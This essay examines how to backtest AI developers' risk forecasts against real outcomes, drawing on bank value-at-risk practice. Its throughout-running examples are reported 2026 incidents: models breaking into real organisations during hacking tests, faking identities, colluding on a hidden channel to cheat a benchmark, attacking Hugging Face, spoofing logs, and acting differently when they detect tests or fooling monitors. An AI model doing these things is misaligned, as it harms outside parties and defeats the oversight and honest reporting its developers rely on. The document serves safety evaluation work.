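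"Foreseen in milder form" is a generous verdict, and "missed" would be just as defensible. If a bank forecasts that it will lose no more than $1 million tomorrow and it loses $50 million, that counts as an exception, even though the bank knew losses were possible. Anthropic published no such limit, but these attacks would have exceeded any reasonable one, and the company concedes that its audits gave it no warning. The milder verdict is useful because it identifies where the warning failed, which is that Anthropic knew about the tendencies but underestimated how far they could go.

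The best-known warnings of 2025 concerned a different problem from the 2026 incidents. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described simulations in which models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic said that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, but called it a plausible future risk for models in more autonomous roles. It later explained that the term refers to a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. In the 2026 incidents, the models were doing the assigned exercise and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal, so anyone who had prepared only for agentic misalignment would have been looking for the wrong behaviour.

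The January break-in is an unusually good test of one claim Anthropic made about Opus 4.6. The company had found that the model behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test, but did not think this was "preventing us from learning about important alignment issues", according to the business news site Upstox. Anthropic did fail to learn about an important issue, but the claim still holds as worded, because it concerned only the effect of the model suspecting a test. In the January run, the model's written reasoning never described its surroundings as a simulation, and the issue was missed because nobody had examined the transcript closely enough.

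### The British tests

UK AISI had a similar experience with Mythos 5, except that it had connected the model to the internet on purpose. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions against third parties. These actions included creating fake online identities and trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. The project's developer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

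The Record reported that UK AISI said its own test design was partly responsible, but that the model's actions were "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The institute's staff test dangerous models as their job and had measured the hacking skills of this model's predecessor, so their surprise is fairly good evidence that the available tests gave little warning of this behaviour.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

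In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They apparently wanted to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

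The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no system card and there is no pre-release statement to score. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Another investigator wrote a post titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both reactions suggest that people would have given such an attack a low probability, but they came after the event and can't be scored as forecasts.

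There had been a warning, though. According to CSIS's timeline, weeks before the attack, models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI discovered the coordination when it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

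This precursor was far more specific than the ones Apollo Research tested for scheming, because it involved the same kind of cheating over the same kind of channel as the later incident. Anyone asked at that point whether the agents would coordinate again should have said it was likely. Whether they would attack another company was harder to predict. A strict scorer might therefore call the case "missed", but OpenAI's main failure was its response to what it had seen.

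Outsiders' knowledge of the incident depends heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part, notes that OpenAI was still investigating at the time, and that confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report was outside the scope of the work.

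### Workarounds on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the break-ins.

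Anthropic had already reported similar behaviour. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The case counts as foreseen because both the behaviour and its low severity match what happened later.

Anthropic's October report describes kinds of behaviour but doesn't give the number of tasks in which they could have occurred, so readers can't calculate a rate to compare with the earlier 0.01%. That figure also came from a different model. A small percentage can still mean many cases, since 0.01% of 100 million completions is 10,000.

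### Does an event during a test count?

Five of the eight cases happened entirely during tests. If such events don't count as outcomes, most of the record disappears.

There are decent reasons for leaving them out. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI attach to their public products, and they were told to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and what happens in a hacking exercise shouldn't count against a forecast about ordinary use.

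On the other hand, the harm was real. A bank would count a loss from a simulation that had been connected to the stock exchange by mistake. Also, the purpose of an alignment audit is to learn how a model tends to behave, and the model has those tendencies before its release.

Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before a release. A break-in at that stage, like the one in January, can't be a result of the release decision, which comes later. It can still be used to check an earlier forecast about the company's models in general. The verdicts on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 therefore compare the incidents with what Anthropic had said about earlier Claude models.

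American lawmakers have taken the narrower view in at least one bill. When two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, they cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. But the bill requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so the attack would not have been reportable.

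Backtests should count test events that harm outsiders, but separately from events in public use. Banks already calculate two results for each day, one with the day's trading and one without. A developer could similarly publish one limit for the product with its safeguards and another for tests without them, so that it would be clear in advance which forecast a break-in contradicts.

Backtesting also requires deciding what kind of failure each incident was, and the first judgment can be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic described its three known incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which would mean they were hardly evidence against its alignment audits. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had been misaligned, and admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

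The July report also treated it as somewhat hopeful that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic later reran the model many times from that point, and it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts, so the original stop seems to have been mostly luck.

METR, an outside evaluator, agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. It has published narrower reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's internal version of that report, so it can't establish what happened in the incidents.

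The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used much more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR did not need an incident to raise that doubt, which shows that an outsider can sometimes find a fault in a safety verdict by checking the evidence behind it, long before the outcome is known.

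### Rebuilding an incident afterwards

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of them and tested its models in each one. In the main simulation, the model received a hacking exercise that it could solve only by leaving the permitted area and going onto a simulated internet. An automated auditor simulated the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. A second simulation gave models ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in.

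| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The 82% for Mythos 5 is little evidence that the test can predict new incidents, even though it picks out the model behind the most worrying one. Anthropic already knew what Mythos 5 had done, and chose an impossible task and a realistic internet because the incident had involved both. If the model had behaved well in the test, the obvious conclusion would have been that the simulation was poor, and the designers could have changed it and tried again. Similarly, a bank that adds the 2008 crash to its data in 2009 will have a model that fits 2008 well, but that fit is little evidence of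 how the model will do in the next crash.

The results for the other models are more informative, since Anthropic had less reason to expect particular numbers, but they don't match the incidents well. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, yet it did better in the simulated exercise than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic considers improvements. With 150 runs per model, gaps of 9 to 11 percentage points are close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that the newer models are safer than Opus 4.7 in this kind of exercise.

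Another Anthropic experiment gives some support. It took the transcript of the Opus 4.7 incident, stopped it where the model first found the real company, and had different models choose the next step. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 82% of the time and Opus 5 just under half the time, compared with 17% for Opus 4.7. But each model got only one turn and continued another model's work, and Anthropic warns against treating the results as rates of real behaviour.

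One explanation for the mismatch is that the simulated exercise mainly detects one kind of failure. The newer models did serious harm only when they had concluded their surroundings were fake, whereas Opus 4.7 knew its target was real and wrongly assumed it had permission. When Anthropic added a notice to the Opus 4.7 transcript forbidding access, the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%. Stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A test built around the Mythos 5 incident could easily miss a model that, like Opus 4.7, wrongly assumes it has permission to act on a real target.

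Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave the sandbox, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 trying more often, at 70% compared with 59% for Mythos 5.

The British tests offer a rough check on the simulated rate of 82%. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 9 of 43 runs (21%). If the runs were independent, a true rate from about 11% to 35% would be consistent with that count. The simulated rate is well above that range, even though "severely harmful" is a stricter standard than "unsanctioned". A higher rate is to be expected, because the auditor was trying to provoke the model and the exercise had no permitted solution. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use.

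By contrast, Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found incidents involving only six of them, or about 0.004%. The runs searched included several models, and the misconfiguration affected only some of them. The rate of serious misbehaviour could therefore be 82%, 21% or 0.004%, depending on the conditions. To forecast incidents, a developer has to know how often each set of conditions will occur.

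Anthropic also recreated part of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already linked flawed training tasks of this kind to misbehaviour, and reported that a spring review flagged problems in over 10% of the company's training environments. The experiment is useful evidence about a possible cause, but it has the same weakness as the other backtests because Anthropic designed the simulation after reading OpenAI's account.

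A rebuilt incident can still be used in a forecast. Anthropic now includes these scenarios in its standard tests before release. It could keep them unchanged, publish a prediction of the maximum rate at which its next model will misbehave in similar exercises, and let somebody else design those exercises. It could also hold an incident back. For example, its researchers could have designed the simulation using only the first three incidents and then predicted what the early Opus 4.6 would do in the fourth. That would have been a small but genuine test, provided that the people making the prediction hadn't seen the transcript.

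### How many incidents has nobody found?

A backtest needs a complete record of outcomes. Otherwise a developer that doesn't look for incidents will seem to have made excellent forecasts.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July, according to the programmer Simon Willison. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own transcripts two days later, and within about a day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

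Anyone who scored Anthropic's tests on 1 July 2026 would therefore have found no break-ins. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has reported yet, and they set money aside for them. A regulator could similarly allow an extra year after an outcome window closes to discover events that happened within it, and revise the score if any turn up.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of exercises that had also been connected to the internet. Anthropic came across these exercises, which included the January break-in, in August while preparing files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

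The search makes a large number of hidden break-ins unlikely, but it doesn't show what share of break-ins the method finds. Finding all four known incidents is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that finds only 47% of incidents. The test was also rather easy, because the searchers knew what those four looked like. They could have measured the method better by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it found.

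The large search also calls for caution because it relied on one model to review the work of others. Anthropic tried a separate Claude-based monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed that written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The large search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but a similar bias could have led it to miss others.

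Transcripts can also be false. In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators who rely on transcripts need a second source, such as network logs or the victim's data.

UK AISI ran its own search and had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's larger search covered evaluations, training and other internal logs. Public information about misuse by customers comes mainly from the reports of Anthropic's threat intelligence team.

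Those reports are detailed, but they don't show how often people misuse the models. Anthropic chooses the most notable and novel cases, and it can describe only operations that it has detected. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit copying. Safeguards may explain this, or the most capable models may have had fewer users, or the people misusing them may have been better at hiding it. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many people used each model and how many attacks Anthropic would normally detect. Anthropic also tries to judge how much AI increased the harm that attackers did. That is the right question for a capability forecast, but nobody can observe what the same attackers would have done without AI.

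Public databases have similar gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to conceal this. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be in the database.

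The number of reports in AI incident databases depends on how many people use AI and how hard anyone looks for incidents, as well as on how AI behaves. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index reported 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. The count alone doesn't show whether incidents per use rose or fell, because the rate would have fallen by 22% if the use of AI doubled over the same period and risen by 25% if use grew by a quarter.

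METR has asked companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A backtest would also need the log to include tasks in which nothing went wrong, sorted by whether the agent had internet access, which safeguards were on and whether the task was possible. Aviation authorities can calculate accident rates because they count ordinary flights as well as crashes. Of the incidents here, the British one comes closest to that standard, because the number of bad runs and the total number of runs are public for one model under one set of conditions.

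## What happens when users, safeguards or the model's behaviour under test change?

A developer can measure exactly how often its model fails and still forecast the wrong number of incidents. That number is roughly a product of three terms:

incidents = uses × share of uses that are risky × chance of failure in each risky use

Suppose a developer expects 10 million conversations a month and thinks 1 in 10,000 will include a request for help with a cyberattack. In tests, the model gives working help with 2% of such requests. The developer therefore forecasts 1,000 requests and 20 incidents a month. After release, people hold 20 million conversations a month, and 2.5 in 10,000 include such a request. That makes 5,000 requests and, at the same 2%, 100 incidents.

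There were 100 incidents, five times the forecast, although the test measured the model's failure rate accurately. The developer was wrong about its users, so more testing of the model could not have prevented the error. But a failure rate of 10% with no change in use would also have produced 100 incidents, so a regulator who sees only the total can't tell whether the test was wrong or use changed.

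The terms also affect one another. A more capable model attracts more people who want to misuse it, and someone who finds a way round its safeguards may tell others, which raises both the share of risky uses and the chance of failure.

### Where OpenAI's forecasts went wrong

In OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had the model reply to old conversations from GPT-5.2. A forecast made this way could fail if people brought different conversations to the new model, or if the simulator didn't work like the live product. Of the two, changes in what users asked were the smaller problem.

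To separate these errors, the researchers waited until people had used GPT-5.4 in real conversations, then ran those conversations through the simulator as well. The model and the conversations were now the same as in real use, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulator. The gap between this simulated rate and the earlier one had to come from the conversations, the only thing that had changed.

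Suppose the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the second simulation gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The forecast is too low by a factor of 3, of which the change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the simulator for a factor of 2.5. The errors can also cancel. If the second simulation gives 5 and the real rate is 10, the forecast matches the real rate even though each part is off by a factor of 2. The developer's forecast for its next model could then be badly wrong if only one of the errors changed.

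Most of the largest errors, including the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its simulator but can't control its users. But the study covered only a mild change in conditions. Both models served the same kind of ChatGPT user, and only about six weeks separated the last GPT-5.2 conversation in the sample from the first GPT-5.4 one. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. When Sheahan and Carroll used the much older WildChat conversations, they had to allow for errors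 of up to a factor of about 11 from the real rate to cover 95% of their forecasts.

Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the median category, these changes were larger than those between models, but above the 75th percentile of variation, the changes between models were larger.

Users may not have caused all of this movement. OpenAI updated its system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's models receive, and made other adjustments during these periods, and the analysis can't separate those effects. Some of the movement is probably also chance. The GPT-5.2 sample averages about 27,000 conversations a week, so a misbehaviour that occurs in 5 per 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week, and its weekly count could easily double or fall to zero by chance.

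A simulator for coding agents also has to imitate files and online services. Williams and colleagues tested how realistic their simulator was by asking a judge based on GPT-5.4 to tell simulated runs from real ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood on that date, records of past tool results and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge or a more capable model under test might still see a difference.

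### When the model recognises a test

If a model notices that its surroundings are artificial, it may behave differently, which adds another error to the forecast. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Measure | In tests | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
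| The model reasons about how someone will oversee or judge its work | 62% to 76% of alignment tests | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |

The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real conversations mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

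If a model behaves the same way inside and outside a test, it does no harm for the model to recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model may register internally that it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the forecast can be far off. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be about 1.1%. If it also misclassifies 5.38% of real tasks as tests, its rate in use will be about 9.5%, almost nine times the forecast.

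A test can also overestimate misbehaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has realised that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If the two rates in the example were swapped, the test would overestimate misbehaviour nearly sevenfold.

OpenAI has found this kind of overestimate in its own tests of agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose mattered, and it performed much better with the correct purpose than with a wrong one. The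 gap between tests and real situations was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A developer that checks only whether its model has noticed the test may therefore miss the effect of what the model thinks the test is for.

A small experiment on newer models fits this finding. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. A model could infer from the line what the test was for, as well as that it was a test. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task.

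If the result holds up, it makes backtesting less useful, because developers may not be able to correct forecasts for a new model using the difference between tests and real use that they measured in earlier ones. In this experiment, the line reduced cheating by a factor of about 1.1 in Fable 5.1 and almost 5 in Fable 5.2, so a correction learned from Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for Fable 5.2.

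Developers don't yet publish the numbers needed for such a correction. In audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to judge whether awareness of the test had affected a real choice. It apparently had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. In one test before release, the same model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure doesn't contradict the 43%, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without this affecting its choices.

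*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. This was honest, but it left no verdict to compare with the model's later behaviour.

Bad results can still be informative when the model thought its surroundings were fake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British security incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in tests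 as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls the test a simulation. A developer should therefore need a good reason to lower its forecast because the model believed it was in a simulation.

### More realistic tests and weaker monitors

Better simulations can fix some of the problem. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes test awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from test awareness caused by the task itself. To isolate the effect of the environment, an automated auditor recreates an ordinary conversation from real use. If the model still suspects a test, the task can't be the reason. Better files and tools can make the environment more convincing, but a request to sabotage a power station may look like a test in any environment.

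Developers can also check whether a model suspects it is being tested more often during their tests than in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being in a test about as often during safety tests as in real conversations, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. The report adds that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is only mildly reassuring.

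The outcome data in a backtest have a similar weakness, because developers rely on automated monitors to count misbehaviour after release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. The accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports in its abstract that some are weakening faster than its researchers had expected.

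If the true rate of misbehaviour rises from 10 to 15 per 100,000 replies between two models, but the share that the monitor catches falls from 90% to 50%, the measured rate falls from 9 to 7.5. A developer that forecast no change would seem to have slightly overestimated the rate, even though it missed a 50% increase.

### When prevention works

Suppose tests suggest that a model could help novices make a biological weapon. The developer adds safeguards and releases the model, and no attack follows within a year. The warning may have been right and the safeguards effective, or it may have been a false alarm.

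When safeguards are in place, a year without an attack provides little evidence about whether a model is dangerous or harmless. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. A dangerous model would have a 20% chance of leading to an attack within the year without safeguards and a 1% chance with them, while a harmless model would have a 0.1% chance either way. A year without an attack would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 44% without safeguards, but only to 49.8% with them.

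If the developer withholds the model, nobody can observe how it would have behaved in use. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the applicants it approved. A developer's record likewise covers only the models it thought safe enough to release. Backtesting against that record can reveal dangers that the tests missed, but few of the tests' false alarms.

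Lenders can partly get around this problem by comparing loan officers. If a bank assigns applications to officers more or less at random, the loans that lenient officers approve give some idea of whether applicants rejected by strict officers would have repaid. The closest equivalent to a lenient officer in AI is a company that releases a model with similar test scores but weaker safeguards, or with weights that anyone can download. What happens after that release is useful evidence, but the model will differ from the better-protected one in more than its safeguards, and there are far fewer models than loan applicants.

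### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A warning that leads to safeguards is also a performative prediction, which is a forecast that influences what it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a change in conditions that the forecast causes, whereas ordinary changes in use would happen anyway. This influence is often the purpose of the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who predicts that a patient will develop a condition in order to prevent it.

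Economists worried long before AI that forecasts could change the outcomes they predict. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern thought that an authoritative economic forecast would always cause activity that made it wrong. Later scholars replied that a forecast can account for its own effect if the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of causing a serious incident without extra safeguards. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the forecast, so a forecast of p reduces the risk to 0.4 × (1 − p). If the forecaster gives the true unprotected risk of 40%, the actual risk falls to 24% and she looks too pessimistic. If she forecasts 28.6%, the actual risk is also 28.6% and her forecast looks accurate. If she forecasts 100%, the safeguards eliminate the risk, but her forecast is the least accurate of the three.

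Release decisions usually don't change smoothly as the forecast risk changes. Suppose the developer withholds any model with a forecast risk above 10%, and a particular model would have a 20% risk if released. If the forecast is 10% or less, the developer releases the model and the risk is 20%. If the forecast is higher, the developer withholds the model and the risk is zero, so no forecast can match the risk that results from it.

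Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is nevertheless always possible, by a statistical standard of accuracy, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. The release example shows how both can be true. A forecaster assessing many such models could give a random half of them a risk just under 10% and the rest a risk just over it. The developer would release half, and a fifth of those would cause incidents, so the overall rate would be 10%, as forecast. Her record would look excellent even though she had picked at random which dangerous models would be released.

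The solution is to forecast something that the release decision doesn't change, such as the chance that a model will cause an incident if released without further safeguards. A forecast of 40% still makes sense after the developer adds safeguards, but nobody can then check it by counting incidents.

### Checking what the safeguards prevented

Developers could fill part of that gap by repeating, after release, the tests with and without safeguards that Bowen and colleagues want companies to report. If outside testers can get the version without safeguards to do the dangerous task within the stated budget, the warning about the model's ability was right, even if no incidents were observed that year.

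A developer could also rerun the requests its safeguards blocked on the unprotected model, in a closed environment. If the safeguards blocked 5,000 requests and the unprotected model gives working help with 400 of them, the safeguards prevented roughly 400 harmful replies. The developer still wouldn't know how many of those replies would have led to an attack, or how many people never asked because they expected a refusal.

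A randomised trial would give a better answer. For a mild problem such as flattery, a developer could switch off one safeguard for a small random group of users and compare their results with other users'. Nobody should switch off safeguards against help with weapons, so the most serious warnings will stay partly untested.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

Changes in use are easier to deal with, because the developer can see them. It could forecast each term separately and set a limit for each one. In the example at the start of the section, the results might look like this:

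| Forecast | Best estimate | Limit | Actual | Exception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per month | 10 million | 15 million | 20 million | Yes |
| Risky requests per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Working help per 100 risky requests | 2 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Incidents per million conversations | 2 | 4 | 5 | Yes |

The test of the model was accurate, but the developer's forecasts of its users were wrong. Comparing only the rate per conversation would account for the growth in use, but not for the larger share of hackers. It would also hide some of the harm, because a rate of 5 incidents per million conversations doesn't show that the public suffered 100 incidents.

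The developer can make this check for many kinds of request at once by weighting its tested failure rates by the actual mix of requests. This is close to the hypothetical result that banks calculate, except that it holds the tested failure rates fixed and lets use change. If the recalculated forecast matches what happened, the tests were sound and the assumptions about use were wrong. The method depends on recognising risky requests, but skilled attackers will disguise theirs as ordinary ones, which would make the risky share look too low.

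More recent data should also reduce the error. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period of past use and later thought that using only the most recent conversations might have been better. A developer could also issue a new forecast every month after release, but it should score each one separately. Otherwise it could correct its figures every month, never record a large error, and hide that the forecast behind its release decision was badly wrong. Later forecasts can help the developer improve its safeguards, but they can't inform the release decision.

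### When is "conditions changed" a fair excuse?

A developer can blame any failed forecast on changed conditions, because conditions always change somehow. Bank supervisors accepted this excuse only for a major shift that affected many markets at once. A comparable event in AI might be a new way of getting round safeguards that works on every company's models. If several developers' forecasts fail together and in the same direction, that is some evidence that the change was hard to foresee. But a developer should have done better if its forecasts failed while a simple forecast based on last month's data did well.

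The developer should also have stated the condition in advance, with a number. An outsider can check "This limit applies while risky requests stay below 2 in 10,000", but "assuming normal use" could excuse any wrong forecast. Changes that the developer makes itself, such as a new system prompt, a free version or access to more tools, shouldn't count as excuses, because it can issue a new forecast before making them.

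Any reason for setting aside failed forecasts has to apply to successful ones too. Suppose a developer publishes 20 limits with 95% confidence and has five exceptions. It blames four on changed conditions, which leaves one exception in 20 and appears to match the stated confidence exactly. But the same conditions also changed for eight of the limits that held. Removing all 12 affected forecasts leaves one exception in eight, which is too small a sample to show much. The developer should therefore publish the number of forecasts it has set aside. If it sets aside most of them, its forecasts aren't much use for release decisions, even if each exclusion is reasonable.

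If a model behaves differently in tests or the simulator is poor, the test was already flawed when the developer made its forecast, so neither problem counts as a change in conditions. OpenAI therefore couldn't have attributed its largest errors on GPT-5.4 to its users.

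## Would penalties improve forecasts or distort them?

Regulators have penalised banks for poor VaR forecasts since the late 1990s, and researchers have studied how banks respond. The forecasts were too cautious in most years, but when banks were short of capital, they seem to have reported too little risk. An AI developer facing penalties could also overstate or understate risk, and it would have more ways to avoid exceptions than a bank has.

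### Banks with too few exceptions

Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied daily value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts and results from six large American banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate forecasts would have produced about 36 exceptions, or days when a bank's loss exceeded its VaR. The banks had 16, and 14 of those came in three months of 1998, when Russia's debt default upset markets. At four of the banks, the average VaR was between 1.6 and more than 3 times the loss it was meant to estimate.

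Canadian banks were even more cautious. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found that losses at the six largest exceeded the banks' Value-at-Risk on two of 7,354 trading days, compared with the 74 days expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

The pattern persists in quiet markets. About three dozen American banks use their own VaR models, and accurate forecasts would produce roughly 23 exceptions a quarter across the group. The *Risk* article *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that the banks never had more than seven in a quarter from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021. The count then ranged from 10 to 30 a quarter until early 2023. That is about what accurate models would produce for the group as a whole, though the article presents it as a sign that some models were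 failing.

Penalties are one possible reason for the caution. A bank with five exceptions may have to hold more capital, but the test doesn't penalise an inflated VaR. Berkowitz and O'Brien suggest that this one-sidedness encourages caution, and Manganelli's (2001) comment on their paper also lists asymmetric penalties as a cause. The most cautious banks in the study had the least modelling experience, which makes sense if they feared penalties and didn't trust their models.

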